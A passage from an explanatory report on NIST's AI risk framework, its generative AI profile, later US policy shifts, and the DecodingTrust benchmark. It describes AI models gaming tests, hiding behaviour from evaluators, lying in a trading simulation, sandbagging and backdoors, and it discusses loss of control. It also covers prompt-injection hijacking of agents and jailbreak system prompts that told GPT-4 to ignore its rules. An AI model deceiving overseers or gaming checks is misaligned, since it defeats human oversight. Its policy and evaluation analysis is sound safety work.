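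NIST accepted the first objection. The August draft has a single list of seven characteristics, and in version 1.0 NIST describes all of them as socio-technical. NIST also adopted some of the Berkeley group's suggested wording, such as "security and resilience" in place of "resilience or ML security", but did not add human oversight to the list.

Merging the groups removed a doubtful distinction, but it also removed useful information. The groups in the March draft showed that NIST considered safety harder to measure than accuracy. The single list doesn't show this difference, although version 1.0 warns elsewhere that experts have not agreed on reliable measures of risk and trustworthiness.

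### A definition built on expectations

For version 1.0, NIST took several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2022. The vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. NIST did not adopt this definition, but it similarly wrote that a trustworthy system often has to satisfy many criteria that matter to interested parties.

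A definition based on expectations is flexible enough to cover both what passengers expect from a self-driving car and what patients expect from a diagnostic program. It can even cover strategic deception and loss of control, if somebody expects a system to report honestly and to stop when told. The definition also requires verification, so a company's assurances are not enough.

The definition is less helpful where expectations are low, conflicting or missing. People who have only used bad translation software may be satisfied with a mediocre program. Employers and job applicants want different things from the same software. Nobody forms expectations about behaviour they haven't thought of. The American committee of 1999 had addressed this last problem by specifying that a system must do what people require and not "other things". That clause rules out unexpected behaviour in general, although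 nobody could test for all of it.

Requiring verification creates another problem. Suppose a company expects its model to be honest with its engineers but has no reliable way to check. Under a strict reading of the definition, the model is not trustworthy until someone finds a way to verify its honesty. In practice, the company may drop honesty from its list of expectations, verify the rest, and feel justified in calling the model trustworthy.

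### The seven characteristics

The first part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The second divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (assign responsibilities), "map" (understand the system and its setting), "measure" (test it) and "manage" (act on the results). Under "measure", NIST says developers should evaluate each characteristic but lets them choose the tests. The last column of the table gives an example for a hospital program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

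| Characteristic | Definition | Source of the definition | What a developer might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use; it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions | ISO 9000 for validation, ISO/IEC TS 5723 for reliability | How many cases the program misses and how many false alarms it raises |
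| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Whether it alerts a nurse when a patient's readings are too unusual for it to judge |
| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorised users; it withstands unexpected events and changes, or degrades gracefully | NIST's wording for security; resilience adapted from ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Whether an intruder could alter its training data, and what happens if a sensor fails |
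| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and somebody answers for its results | NIST's wording | Whether records show which data went into it and who approved its use |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means for its purpose | NIST's wording, with reference to its earlier reports | Whether a doctor can see which readings set off an alarm |
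| Privacy-enhanced | Norms and practices around the system protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity | NIST's wording, with reference to its Privacy Framework | Whether an outsider could work out a patient's illness from the output |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers address equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination | NIST's wording, with reference to its report on bias | Whether it misses more cases among women than among men |

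The first characteristic, valid and reliable, is the base for the others, since a program meant to detect sepsis is useless if it fails to do so, however well it protects privacy. NIST links accountability and transparency to all the other characteristics. It warns that characteristics can conflict, as when hiding personal details makes predictions less accurate. It also warns that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. Measuring a conflict doesn't resolve it, so managers have to decide openly and give their reasons.

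ISO supplied definitions for the properties that engineers had been specifying for decades. NIST mostly used its own words for the others, and some readers found its treatment of them confused. In notes on NIST's August draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected that only people and organisations can be accountable, and that "privacy-enhanced" sounds like a marketing slogan. His first point matters in practice because, if accountability is a characteristic of the program, a hospital could treat it as something it bought from the supplier.

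NIST treats explainability as a way to help people make sense of a system's output, although it might also seem a natural defence against a deceptive model because it concerns what happens inside. NIST assumes that people perceive risk when they cannot understand the output, and recommends descriptions suited to their role and skill. Such a description can reassure a doctor without faithfully showing how the program reached its result. The March draft listed a "lack of fidelity or consistency" in methods of explanation among the risks, but the section on explainability in version 1.0 no longer includes that warning.

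NIST addresses human oversight in the second part of the framework. It says organisations should define and document their oversight processes and assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use". In an appendix, NIST notes that some systems, such as those that improve video compression, need no oversight. It adds that researchers still have to study how able and motivated people are to challenge a machine's output.

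### Models that hide their behaviour from testers

Suppose a company tests a model that writes and runs code. If the model detects signs of the test and asks permission before deleting files, but deletes them without asking in ordinary use, it is engaging in strategic deception.

Whether the model is "safe" depends on the phrase "under defined conditions". The model passes if the company counts only the test conditions, but if ordinary use is included, the model is unsafe by definition, even though the company's results would still show it as safe. NIST asks developers to demonstrate that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. But the model in the example behaves well in demonstrations and has not reached those limits.

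Other parts of version 1.0 would help. It recommends that developers test in conditions similar to real use, which makes it harder for a model to tell when it is being tested, and that they keep monitoring the system afterwards. It also recommends that people who did not build the system take part in regular assessments, and that organisations record the risks they cannot measure and consider ways to track them. A company that followed these recommendations would probably notice the missing files, but it would have more trouble if the model had also falsified the record of its actions.

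"Secure and resilient" fits the case less well. NIST's examples of security problems are altered inputs that fool a model, tampering with training data, and theft of the model or its data, all of which involve a human attacker. A hidden tendency to delete files in certain situations would count as a security failure if someone had tampered with the training data to cause it, but if it developed during ordinary training, a security team would have no intruder to look for. The 1999 committee and the European group had left the same gap.

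NIST calls a system resilient if, among other things, it maintains its "functions and structure in the face of internal and external change". Taken literally, this could describe a model that resists its developers' attempts to correct it, because the definition doesn't distinguish corrections from disturbances. NIST plainly meant disruptions such as a failed sensor, and its section on safety calls for the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended functions.

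A model that hides its behaviour can violate the definition of "safe", and in some cases that of "secure", but neither characteristic would lead a developer to look for such a model. NIST warns that people can "game" the metrics institutions develop, but it does not warn that the system under test could do the same.

### Comments on catastrophic risk

NIST's early passage on catastrophic risk came from an outside suggestion. When the agency asked in 2021 what made AI risks hard to manage, the Future of Life Institute mentioned effects that are long-term, improbable, systemic and severe. It recommended managing the combined risk from all such effects and working proactively on alignment. NIST used nearly the same sentences in its December 2021 concept paper. It called for attention to "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", but replaced the institute's "catastrophic or even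 existential risks" with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks".

Groups that work on these risks were pleased. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) thanked NIST and argued that a tool without these ideas would fail organisations trying to prepare for the consequences of AI. The *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, also expressed support and noted that leading researchers and companies, as well as the British government, shared the concern.

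The March draft, released three months later, omitted the passage. It kept a remark that some risks may be latent now and grow as systems evolve, along with examples such as large-scale harm to the financial system. When NIST introduced the draft, it said it had incorporated the feedback it received but did not explain the removal.

Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore the passage and gave three reasons. The first was the arrival of general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which companies can build into many products. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. The second was that it costs less to deal with a risk early. The third was that NIST's 2012 guide to assessing security risks already had a scale that includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

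Others made similar requests. The Future of Life Institute wanted the idea restored in version 1.0. Chaudhari, in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, cited COVID-19 as an example of what happens when a society fails to prepare for an unlikely disaster. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, went further in its *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, asking for a new characteristic covering misuse and a new guiding principle called "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions".

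NIST met these requests in part. Version 1.0 acknowledges that AI risks can be long-term, improbable, systemic and severe. It also goes beyond the concept paper by saying that where "catastrophic risks are present", developers should safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risks sufficiently. NIST added the words "abuse or misuse" to its account of resilience, as the Berkeley group had suggested.

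The NIST framework did not bring back the topic of aligning advanced systems. According to version 1.0, responsible practices help to "align the decisions" that people make about AI with the intended aims and values. That is good advice for managers, but they can follow it and still have a model that pursues something else. The sentence about stopping is similarly limited, because it applies once an organisation has found a catastrophic risk, and the framework has no specific procedure for finding one.

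### The Berkeley supplements

Some of the Berkeley researchers wrote the missing guidance. In June 2022 Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, which they offered to NIST for version 1.0 and to anyone else who wanted to use it. They reported that NIST had seen a need to turn high-level principles on catastrophic risk into guidance that organisations could act on. That may explain why the agency dropped a passage that raised a concern but gave no procedure for addressing it. Their paper recommends that organisations look for unintended uses and misuses of a system, cover factors that could lead to catastrophe in their risk assessments, and report on those factors.

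Jessica Newman, who had also signed the comments on the March draft, took up their other complaint, that NIST's list was too short. Her *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names about 150 properties and connects them with NIST's seven characteristics and with the stages of a system's life. A developer is more likely to find a neglected concern in the longer list, and can see at which stage to deal with it. But few companies will check every property, so somebody still has to choose which ones to check, and the supplements have no more official force than any other outside advice.

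### Why the framework is voluntary and general

Congress had asked for a voluntary framework, and NIST sets standards rather than regulating companies. NIST also did not want to set one level of acceptable risk for everybody, because that level depends on the use, the sector and the law. It preferred to describe outcomes and let organisations of any size choose how to reach them. In the August draft, NIST added that debates about AI policy were still "live and evolving", and that the framework should work under whatever laws resulted.

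NIST made the framework apply to any AI system partly because the statute had asked for properties common across all sectors. It also wanted a company buying a model and the company that built it to be able to discuss the model's risks in the same terms. NIST provided for "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular settings, such as hiring, and in 2024 it published one for generative AI.

The framework's general wording is harder to apply to the most capable systems. Barrett and colleagues had warned NIST against writing as if each system had a single intended use, because a general-purpose model has many and its developer cannot foresee them all. Version 1.0 includes several references to "uses", but its provision on deactivating a system still compares the system's behaviour with its "intended use". That standard is clear for the sepsis program, but the developer of a model that can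 write code, give legal advice and send emails first has to define what would count as departing from it.

The voluntary approach also lets developers set the most important thresholds. An organisation chooses its own risk tolerance, decides whether a system stays within it, and may use only the parts of the framework that suit its needs and resources. A company could therefore truthfully say it uses the framework without ever having tested whether its model shuts down when instructed.

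## NIST's generative AI profile and later changes to the American terms

In April 2024 NIST published draft guidance on generative AI that listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems among the risks. NIST removed both phrases from the final text in July, although several research groups had asked it to say more about these subjects. After taking office the following January, the Trump administration took "safety" out of the name of the government's AI testing institute and ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the 2023 framework.

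### A profile for generative AI

A hospital that writes a NIST profile for its diagnostic software picks the steps in the general framework that suit its legal duties, budget and tolerance for risk. NIST calls its generative AI profile "cross-sectoral" because it covers a technology that banks, schools and hospitals all use. President Biden asked for the profile in Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and it is voluntary, like the framework.

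CIO Dive reported that a public working group of 2,500 members contributed to the draft, which offered developers 400 ways to manage specific threats. The group limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure, and NIST wrote the suggested actions mainly around these four subjects. The choice of subjects did not by itself rule out tests for deception, which could easily have been part of testing before deployment.

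The final version is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered NIST AI 600-1. It has twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** false statements made with confidence, often called hallucinations.
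3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime.
4. **Data privacy:** leaks and unauthorised use of personal data.
5. **Environmental impacts:** damage from the computing power that models need.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenisation:** discrimination, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people relating to AI systems in unhealthy or mistaken ways.
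8. **Information integrity:** false or unverified content on a large scale.
9. **Information security:** help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems.
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** above all sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data, models and software from suppliers that nobody vetted properly.

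NIST linked each risk to some of the seven characteristics in its 2023 framework. In a footnote, it also suggested sorting the risks into malfunctions, misuse and effects on society, a scheme it took partly from an international scientific report that the British government had commissioned. NIST listed confabulation, bias, privacy, dangerous recommendations and faulty components as malfunctions, but not loss of control, which the report includes.

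### The entry on human-AI configuration

The law firm Sheppard Mullin's client note *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) reproduces the twelve risks of the April draft. Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, uses the same wording in *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024). The entry on human-AI configuration is a single sentence in both the draft and the final version.

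| Part of the entry | Draft, April 2024 | Final version, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Arrangement or interaction of humans and AI systems" | "Arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" |
| Unreasonable distrust of software | "algorithmic aversion" | Kept |
| Excessive trust in software | "automation bias or over-reliance" | Kept |
| Goals | "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" | Deleted |
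| Deception | "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | Deleted |
| Treating software as a person | "anthropomorphization" | Kept, with "inappropriately" added |
| Attachment | "emotional entanglement" | Kept |
| Misuse | "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans" | Moved to the general introduction |

The final version omits the draft's two phrases about the system's own behaviour, which said that it might pursue the wrong goal or hide what it was doing. NIST's longer discussion of the entry doesn't mention the subject either. The final wording covers only what can go wrong for the human, who may trust the system too much or too little, take it for a person, or become attached to it.

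NIST moved the wording on misuse elsewhere but did not add the phrase about goals to any other entry. A little of the material on deception reappears under confabulation. The draft defined confabulation as confident false content, and the final version adds that users may be "misled or deceived" by it. NIST also notes there that a language model could falsely claim to be human, a problem European writers called covert AI.

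Confabulation is a poor substitute for the draft's language on deceptive behaviour, which NIST deleted. NIST describes confabulation as a natural result of how language models work, because they predict the next word and a likely word may be false. A model that invents a court case this way isn't hiding anything. The draft had attributed deceptive behaviour to "programming or anticipated human validation", which seems to mean that a system misleads people because someone built it to, or because it predicts that they will approve. The programming assistant that changes a failing test and reports success fits the second description. Its developer could record the false report as a confabulation and try to make the model more accurate, but a more capable assistant might disguise the altered test better.

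### NIST's reason and the commenters' requests

NIST did not explain the deletion in the entry itself, but a general rule in the final text may account for it. The profile covers risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". NIST added that later versions might include more risks as evidence appeared.

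The many organisations that commented on the draft included OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, as well as groups that work on severe risks from AI (NIST, 2024). Some of these groups thought the draft contained too little about deception and control, and none of the three whose requests are described next wanted NIST to say less.

In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) gave NIST the best reason to change the entry. The six researchers, all affiliated with the research organisation GovAI, pointed out that the entry combined problems with quite different harms and remedies, such as people's distrust of software and a model's capacity to deceive. A company can address distrust by training its staff, while deception calls for tests of the model. The researchers suggested defining risks more narrowly and adding several new ones, including "persuasion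 and deception" and "loss of control". NIST's deletion made the entry more coherent, but NIST gave neither of these subjects its own entry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how advanced AI might escape human control, asked for a separate category called misalignment. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) argued that a system can pursue the wrong goal even when nobody is interacting with it, so the problem doesn't belong under human-AI configuration. Its example from existing models was sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. MIRI also proposed that developers check whether a system can evade or manipulate evaluations, run exercises in which they treat it as an adversary of their own safety measures, and not assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. It said they should be able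 to switch a system off even when doing so would cost them a lot of money.

The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* went further and asked for an entry on "takeover risk", the possibility that AI systems could permanently escape human control. The Center, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that writing a strategic plan is not fundamentally different from writing an essay, and that models able to do both would soon work as agents, carrying out tasks for people. It expected such agents to become as common as chatbots within a few years. A permanent takeover was speculative in NIST's sense, but the forecast about agents matched the following two years better than NIST's list did, since the list mostly treats models as producers of content.

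NIST's rule suits a voluntary guide for ordinary companies, which can't do much about dangers that nobody has observed. MIRI itself conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. Its first entry, on weapons, begins "In the future". There NIST cites recent research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine does, and acknowledges that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. It kept the entry anyway and recommended monitoring the risk.

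The evidence for deception was at least as good. Murray and colleagues had referred NIST to a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on an illegal tip and then lied to its manager about why. They also cited a study led by Anthropic researchers, who had trained models to behave badly when a certain signal appeared and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Both situations were artificial, so neither experiment shows how often models deceive people in ordinary use. But they do show that such behaviour was possible in existing models, and NIST lacked comparable evidence for some of the weapons capabilities on its list.

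As in 2022, researchers at Berkeley wrote guidance on what NIST had left out. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) builds on NIST's profile and expands on deception and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### Guidance on the misuse of the most capable models

The US government also treated the most capable models separately. In November 2023 it announced the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to test advanced models and write guidance for their developers. Executive Order 14110 had singled out "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of what such a model might do were making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and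 allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. The think tank IAPS (2024) quoted the third example in a submission to NIST.

President Biden had thus put strategic deception and loss of control in the legal definition of the models that worried him most. Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for such deception, reminded NIST that the order treated it as a key challenge. Five months later, still working under the same order, NIST deleted deceptive behaviour from its profile.

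The U.S. AI Safety Institute could have covered the subject in its own guidance but chose the narrower subject of misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) came out as a draft in July, the same month as the final profile. It advises developers to estimate how people might misuse a planned model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. A developer following this advice might test how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and hold back the model if its safeguards were too weak.

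Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, so NIST's draft guidance applies when a criminal asks a model to write a program that escapes detection, but not when a model disables its own monitoring while working on a harmless task. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the draft but noted that developers would also need guidance on accidents and misalignment. NIST published a second draft in January 2025. It repeated the executive order's definition, including the words on evading human control, but was still about misuse.

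NIST therefore had one document on generative AI in general and another on the most dangerous models, and neither gave misaligned goals a category of their own. The profile was limited to risks with existing evidence, and the other guidance was limited to misuse. Both limits were sensible, but together they left out a model that deceives its developers for its own ends.

### The change of government

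President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. At an AI summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

In March the magazine Wired reported that NIST had sent a new cooperation agreement to the institute's research partners. The previous agreement had asked them to help with "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The new one dropped all three terms, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It asked partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", and to promote human flourishing and economic competitiveness. One unnamed researcher who worked with the institute warned that algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics could go unchecked if researchers ignored fairness, and another questioned what human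 flourishing means.

On 3 June the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour.

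The institute's subject changed less than its new name suggests. Its draft guidance had already focused on deliberate misuse, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" resembles the rule about evidence that NIST had adopted under President Biden. Fairness lost much more official support than control did, because the government had made fairness a stated aim and then withdrew it.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs NIST to revise the framework itself and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It sets no deadline. The administration said it wanted AI systems to reflect objective truth rather than "social engineering agendas", and did not want government policy to interfere with free speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, replied that the government should not act as a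 ministry of truth for AI.

Both sides appealed to freedom from government interference. The administration had a point, because an agency that defines misinformation can pressure companies to suppress lawful opinions, even through a voluntary guide. But "ideological bias" has the same weakness, because officials must decide which answers are biased, and a company that wants government contracts has good reason to agree with them. False statements also still cause harm when NIST stops using the word "misinformation", and a bank still needs to know whether its chatbot gives customers wrong information about their loans.

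If NIST extends the order to the generative AI profile, it will have to rewrite the entry on information integrity, and probably parts of those on bias and environmental impacts. It won't need to edit references to deception in the entry on human-AI configuration for political reasons, because it had already removed them a year before the plan. In one respect, the plan supports research on control more than the profile does. It calls for a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness against attack, with CAISI as one of the partners.

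### What the center tests

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on abilities, costs and security. In one test, it gave AI agents an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions, such as to send fraudulent emails, in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, a form of misinformation, although the Action Plan had ordered that word removed from NIST's framework two months earlier.

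The hijacking test measures whether an outsider can take over an agent. This matters for a system that reads strangers' emails, but the test provides little information about what the agent does when nobody attacks it. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. Most of its request concerned attacks, but it also mentioned agents that endanger security without any attacker, because they exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. NIST had deleted misalignment from the profile eighteen months earlier, and it was now back in an American government document as a security problem.

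*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies and described the request as centred on novel risks such as attacks on models in use. Apollo Research raised a danger in its reply that guidance for customers tends to miss. AI companies also use agents internally, above all to automate their own research, and such an agent may have access to the code and training of its successors before anyone outside the company has seen the agent.

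NIST has also turned to monitoring AI systems after release. In a report for the agency, NIST AI 800-4, Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) write that monitoring should confirm that a system works as expected and track unforeseen outputs. They found that tested methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring were still at an early stage.

In a presentation that April, NIST (2026) described a tool it calls a measurement probe, which separates an AI system's answer into individual claims and checks each one against the source the system cites. A second language model does this checking under strict written rules. The probe could expose some strategic deception, because the check doesn't depend on why a claim is false. For instance, it could catch the programming assistant's report that the fault is gone if it could compare the report with a test record that the assistant couldn't change.

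## DecodingTrust, a benchmark for language models from 2023

Before 2023, researchers mostly tested language models for one weakness at a time. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), or AdvGLUE, used 14 kinds of attack to alter the questions in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and the language models of the day did badly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, compared 30 models on several measures at once, because most earlier benchmarks concentrated on accuracy and left other qualities to separate data sets, if they covered them at all. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists HELM's seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

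*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) grouped tests of this kind under the term trustworthiness. The 19 researchers, most of them at the University of Illinois, Stanford and Berkeley, tested the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. People were already proposing to use such models in healthcare and finance, where mistakes can be serious. The eight dimensions tested, which the researchers called "perspectives," were toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to manipulate, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely, including harmful ones.

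### What the eight tests measured

A chat model receives a system prompt, in which a developer sets its role and tone, followed by the user's message. In several tests, DecodingTrust asked the same questions under a neutral system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") and under another that told the model to misbehave.

DecodingTrust tested toxicity by having the models continue unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection drawn from the web. It used 1,200 openings that tend to provoke abusive text and 1,200 harmless ones. It generated 25 continuations of each, and an automatic classifier called Perspective API rated them from 0 to 1. The "toxicity probability" is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4 reached 31% on the provocative openings and 0.3% on the harmless ones. Under a prompt that told it to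 ignore OpenAI's rules and be rude, it reached 100% on both. Between the same two prompts, GPT-3.5 rose from 32% to 98% on the provocative openings and from 1.2% to 99% on the harmless ones.

DecodingTrust tested stereotype bias by combining 24 groups of people with 16 stereotypes in three wordings each, which made 1,152 statements, and asking each model 25 times whether it agreed with each one. GPT-4 agreed about 1% of the time under the neutral prompt, 7% when the system prompt permitted offensive answers, and 60% when the prompt told it to be biased against the group in the statement. GPT-3.5 agreed 36% of the time under that last prompt.

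Adversarial robustness means giving the right answer even after an attacker has changed the wording of a question. DecodingTrust tested this with AdvGLUE and a harder version, AdvGLUE++, made by altering questions until they fooled three smaller open models. GPT-4 answered 78% of the AdvGLUE questions correctly, but 56% of those altered to fool Alpaca, one of the smaller models. Misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" reversed one of GPT-4's answers.

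Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data. The team rewrote 872 short texts from SST-2, a data set for telling positive opinions from negative ones, in styles such as Shakespeare's and the Bible's. In the biblical style, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94% to 83%, and GPT-3.5's from 89% to 63%. The team also asked about news from early 2023, which it assumed neither model had seen in training. GPT-4 declined to answer 73% of these questions and GPT-3.5 declined 36%. The team counted refusals in GPT-4's favour because the models often made up an answer when they didn't refuse.

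The third kind of robustness concerns misleading examples. Users can show a model a few solved cases before asking their own question, and an attacker might tamper with these. In one experiment, the team took 16 negative texts from SST-2, inserted the meaningless word "cf" into eight of them, and labelled those eight positive. GPT-4 then labelled 89% of new texts containing "cf" as positive, while classifying 95% of ordinary texts correctly. The attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 only 30% of the time.

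To test privacy, the team tried to get the models to reveal about 3,300 email addresses from a public archive of messages by employees of Enron, an energy company. When the researchers supplied five examples and the part of the address after the @ sign, GPT-4 gave the right address up to 48% of the time. Without that part, it almost never did. The researchers also told the models secrets about a person and asked them to pass the secrets on. GPT-4 sometimes did so if the researchers had said they were telling it "confidentially", but not if they had said "in confidence".

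The machine ethics test uses ETHICS, a data set of short descriptions of everyday actions, and has the models judge whether each action is wrong. GPT-4 judged 96% of the shortest cases correctly. DecodingTrust then took 200 wrong actions and counted how many the models accepted. GPT-4 accepted 4% at first, and all of them once the prompt included a statement that everything can be considered "not wrong". GPT-3.5's rate rose from 6% to 20%.

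For fairness, the models had to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using a data set called Adult. The main measure is the demographic parity difference:

*difference = | share of men predicted to earn more − share of women predicted to earn more |*

If a model predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women, the difference is 0.28. DecodingTrust found this difference in GPT-4's predictions after giving the model 32 examples in which every man had a high income and no woman did. With balanced examples, the difference was 0.10.

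### How the team calculated the scores

The full set of tests contains about 536,000 prompts per model. Running them cost roughly $9,000 for GPT-4 and $500 for GPT-3.5. An appendix explains how the results become eight scores out of 100, one for each perspective, with higher scores being better.

The toxicity score averages eight results, from four sets of openings under two system prompts. Each result starts from the most toxic of a model's 25 continuations, averaged over all the openings in the set. GPT-4's score is therefore:

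*(89 + 62 + 76 + 76 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 5) / 8 ≈ 41*

The first four numbers come from the neutral prompt and average 76, while the last four come from the hostile prompt and average 6.5. The combined score of 41 describes neither situation. A company would care mostly about the first average if it writes its own system prompts and keeps attackers away from them, but about the second if it lets strangers write them.

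The machine ethics score has four parts:

| Part of the score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements without examples | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Correct judgements with examples | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Wrong actions recognised despite hostile prompts | 80.1 | 45.5 |
| Wrong actions recognised despite added excuses | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Average | 86.4 | 76.6 |

The excuses are short sentences added to the description, such as that the action was accidental or only imagined. GPT-4 made better judgements in ordinary conditions but still got the lower score. The formula can also give a model that makes no moral distinctions almost the same score as GPT-4. If right and wrong actions are about equally common in the data, a model that labels every action as wrong gets about 50 on each of the first two parts and 100 on each of the others, for an average of 75.

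Some of the other scores also reward unhelpful behaviour. A model that predicts a low income for everyone gets a perfect fairness score, because it treats men and women alike. Wang and colleagues also scored six open models, and four of them got exactly 100 for fairness in every setting. The researchers caution that a model with a high fairness score can be poor at predicting. On the questions about recent news, refusals count as much as correct answers, so a model that refuses every question scores 100. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 99.8 on that part. It also had the best or joint best scores for toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy and fairness. The researchers believed its developers had made it less biased and more careful. That may well be true, but these scores don't distinguish care from a general reluctance to answer.

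The team published its test code and an interactive display of the results so that others could add models. It warned that its findings applied to model versions from a particular time. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a study of six years of the TrustNLP research workshop, describes DecodingTrust as one of the first holistic evaluation protocols for proprietary models, which companies sell access to but don't release. It groups DecodingTrust with TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark that also covers fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, and calls such frameworks valuable snapshots.

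### Where the eight perspectives came from

The introduction to *DecodingTrust* presents the eight perspectives without explaining why the team chose them. It refers to earlier benchmarks, including AdvGLUE and HELM, but to no policy documents. Near the end of the paper, after a long review of existing tests for each perspective, Wang and colleagues discuss the draft EU AI Act, the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They find the EU's proposed rules on robustness and security highly relevant to their work on robustness and privacy. They do not cite the European expert group's guidelines or the lists from NIST and the OECD.

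DecodingTrust's subjects still overlap a good deal with the EU requirements of 2019 and the NIST characteristics of 2023.

| Perspective | Closest EU requirement | Closest NIST characteristic | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | None | None | RealToxicityPrompts |
| Stereotype bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | New statements |
| Adversarial robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | AdvGLUE and an extension |
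| Out-of-distribution robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | SST-2; news questions |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Existing language tasks with altered examples |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Enron emails; invented personal details |
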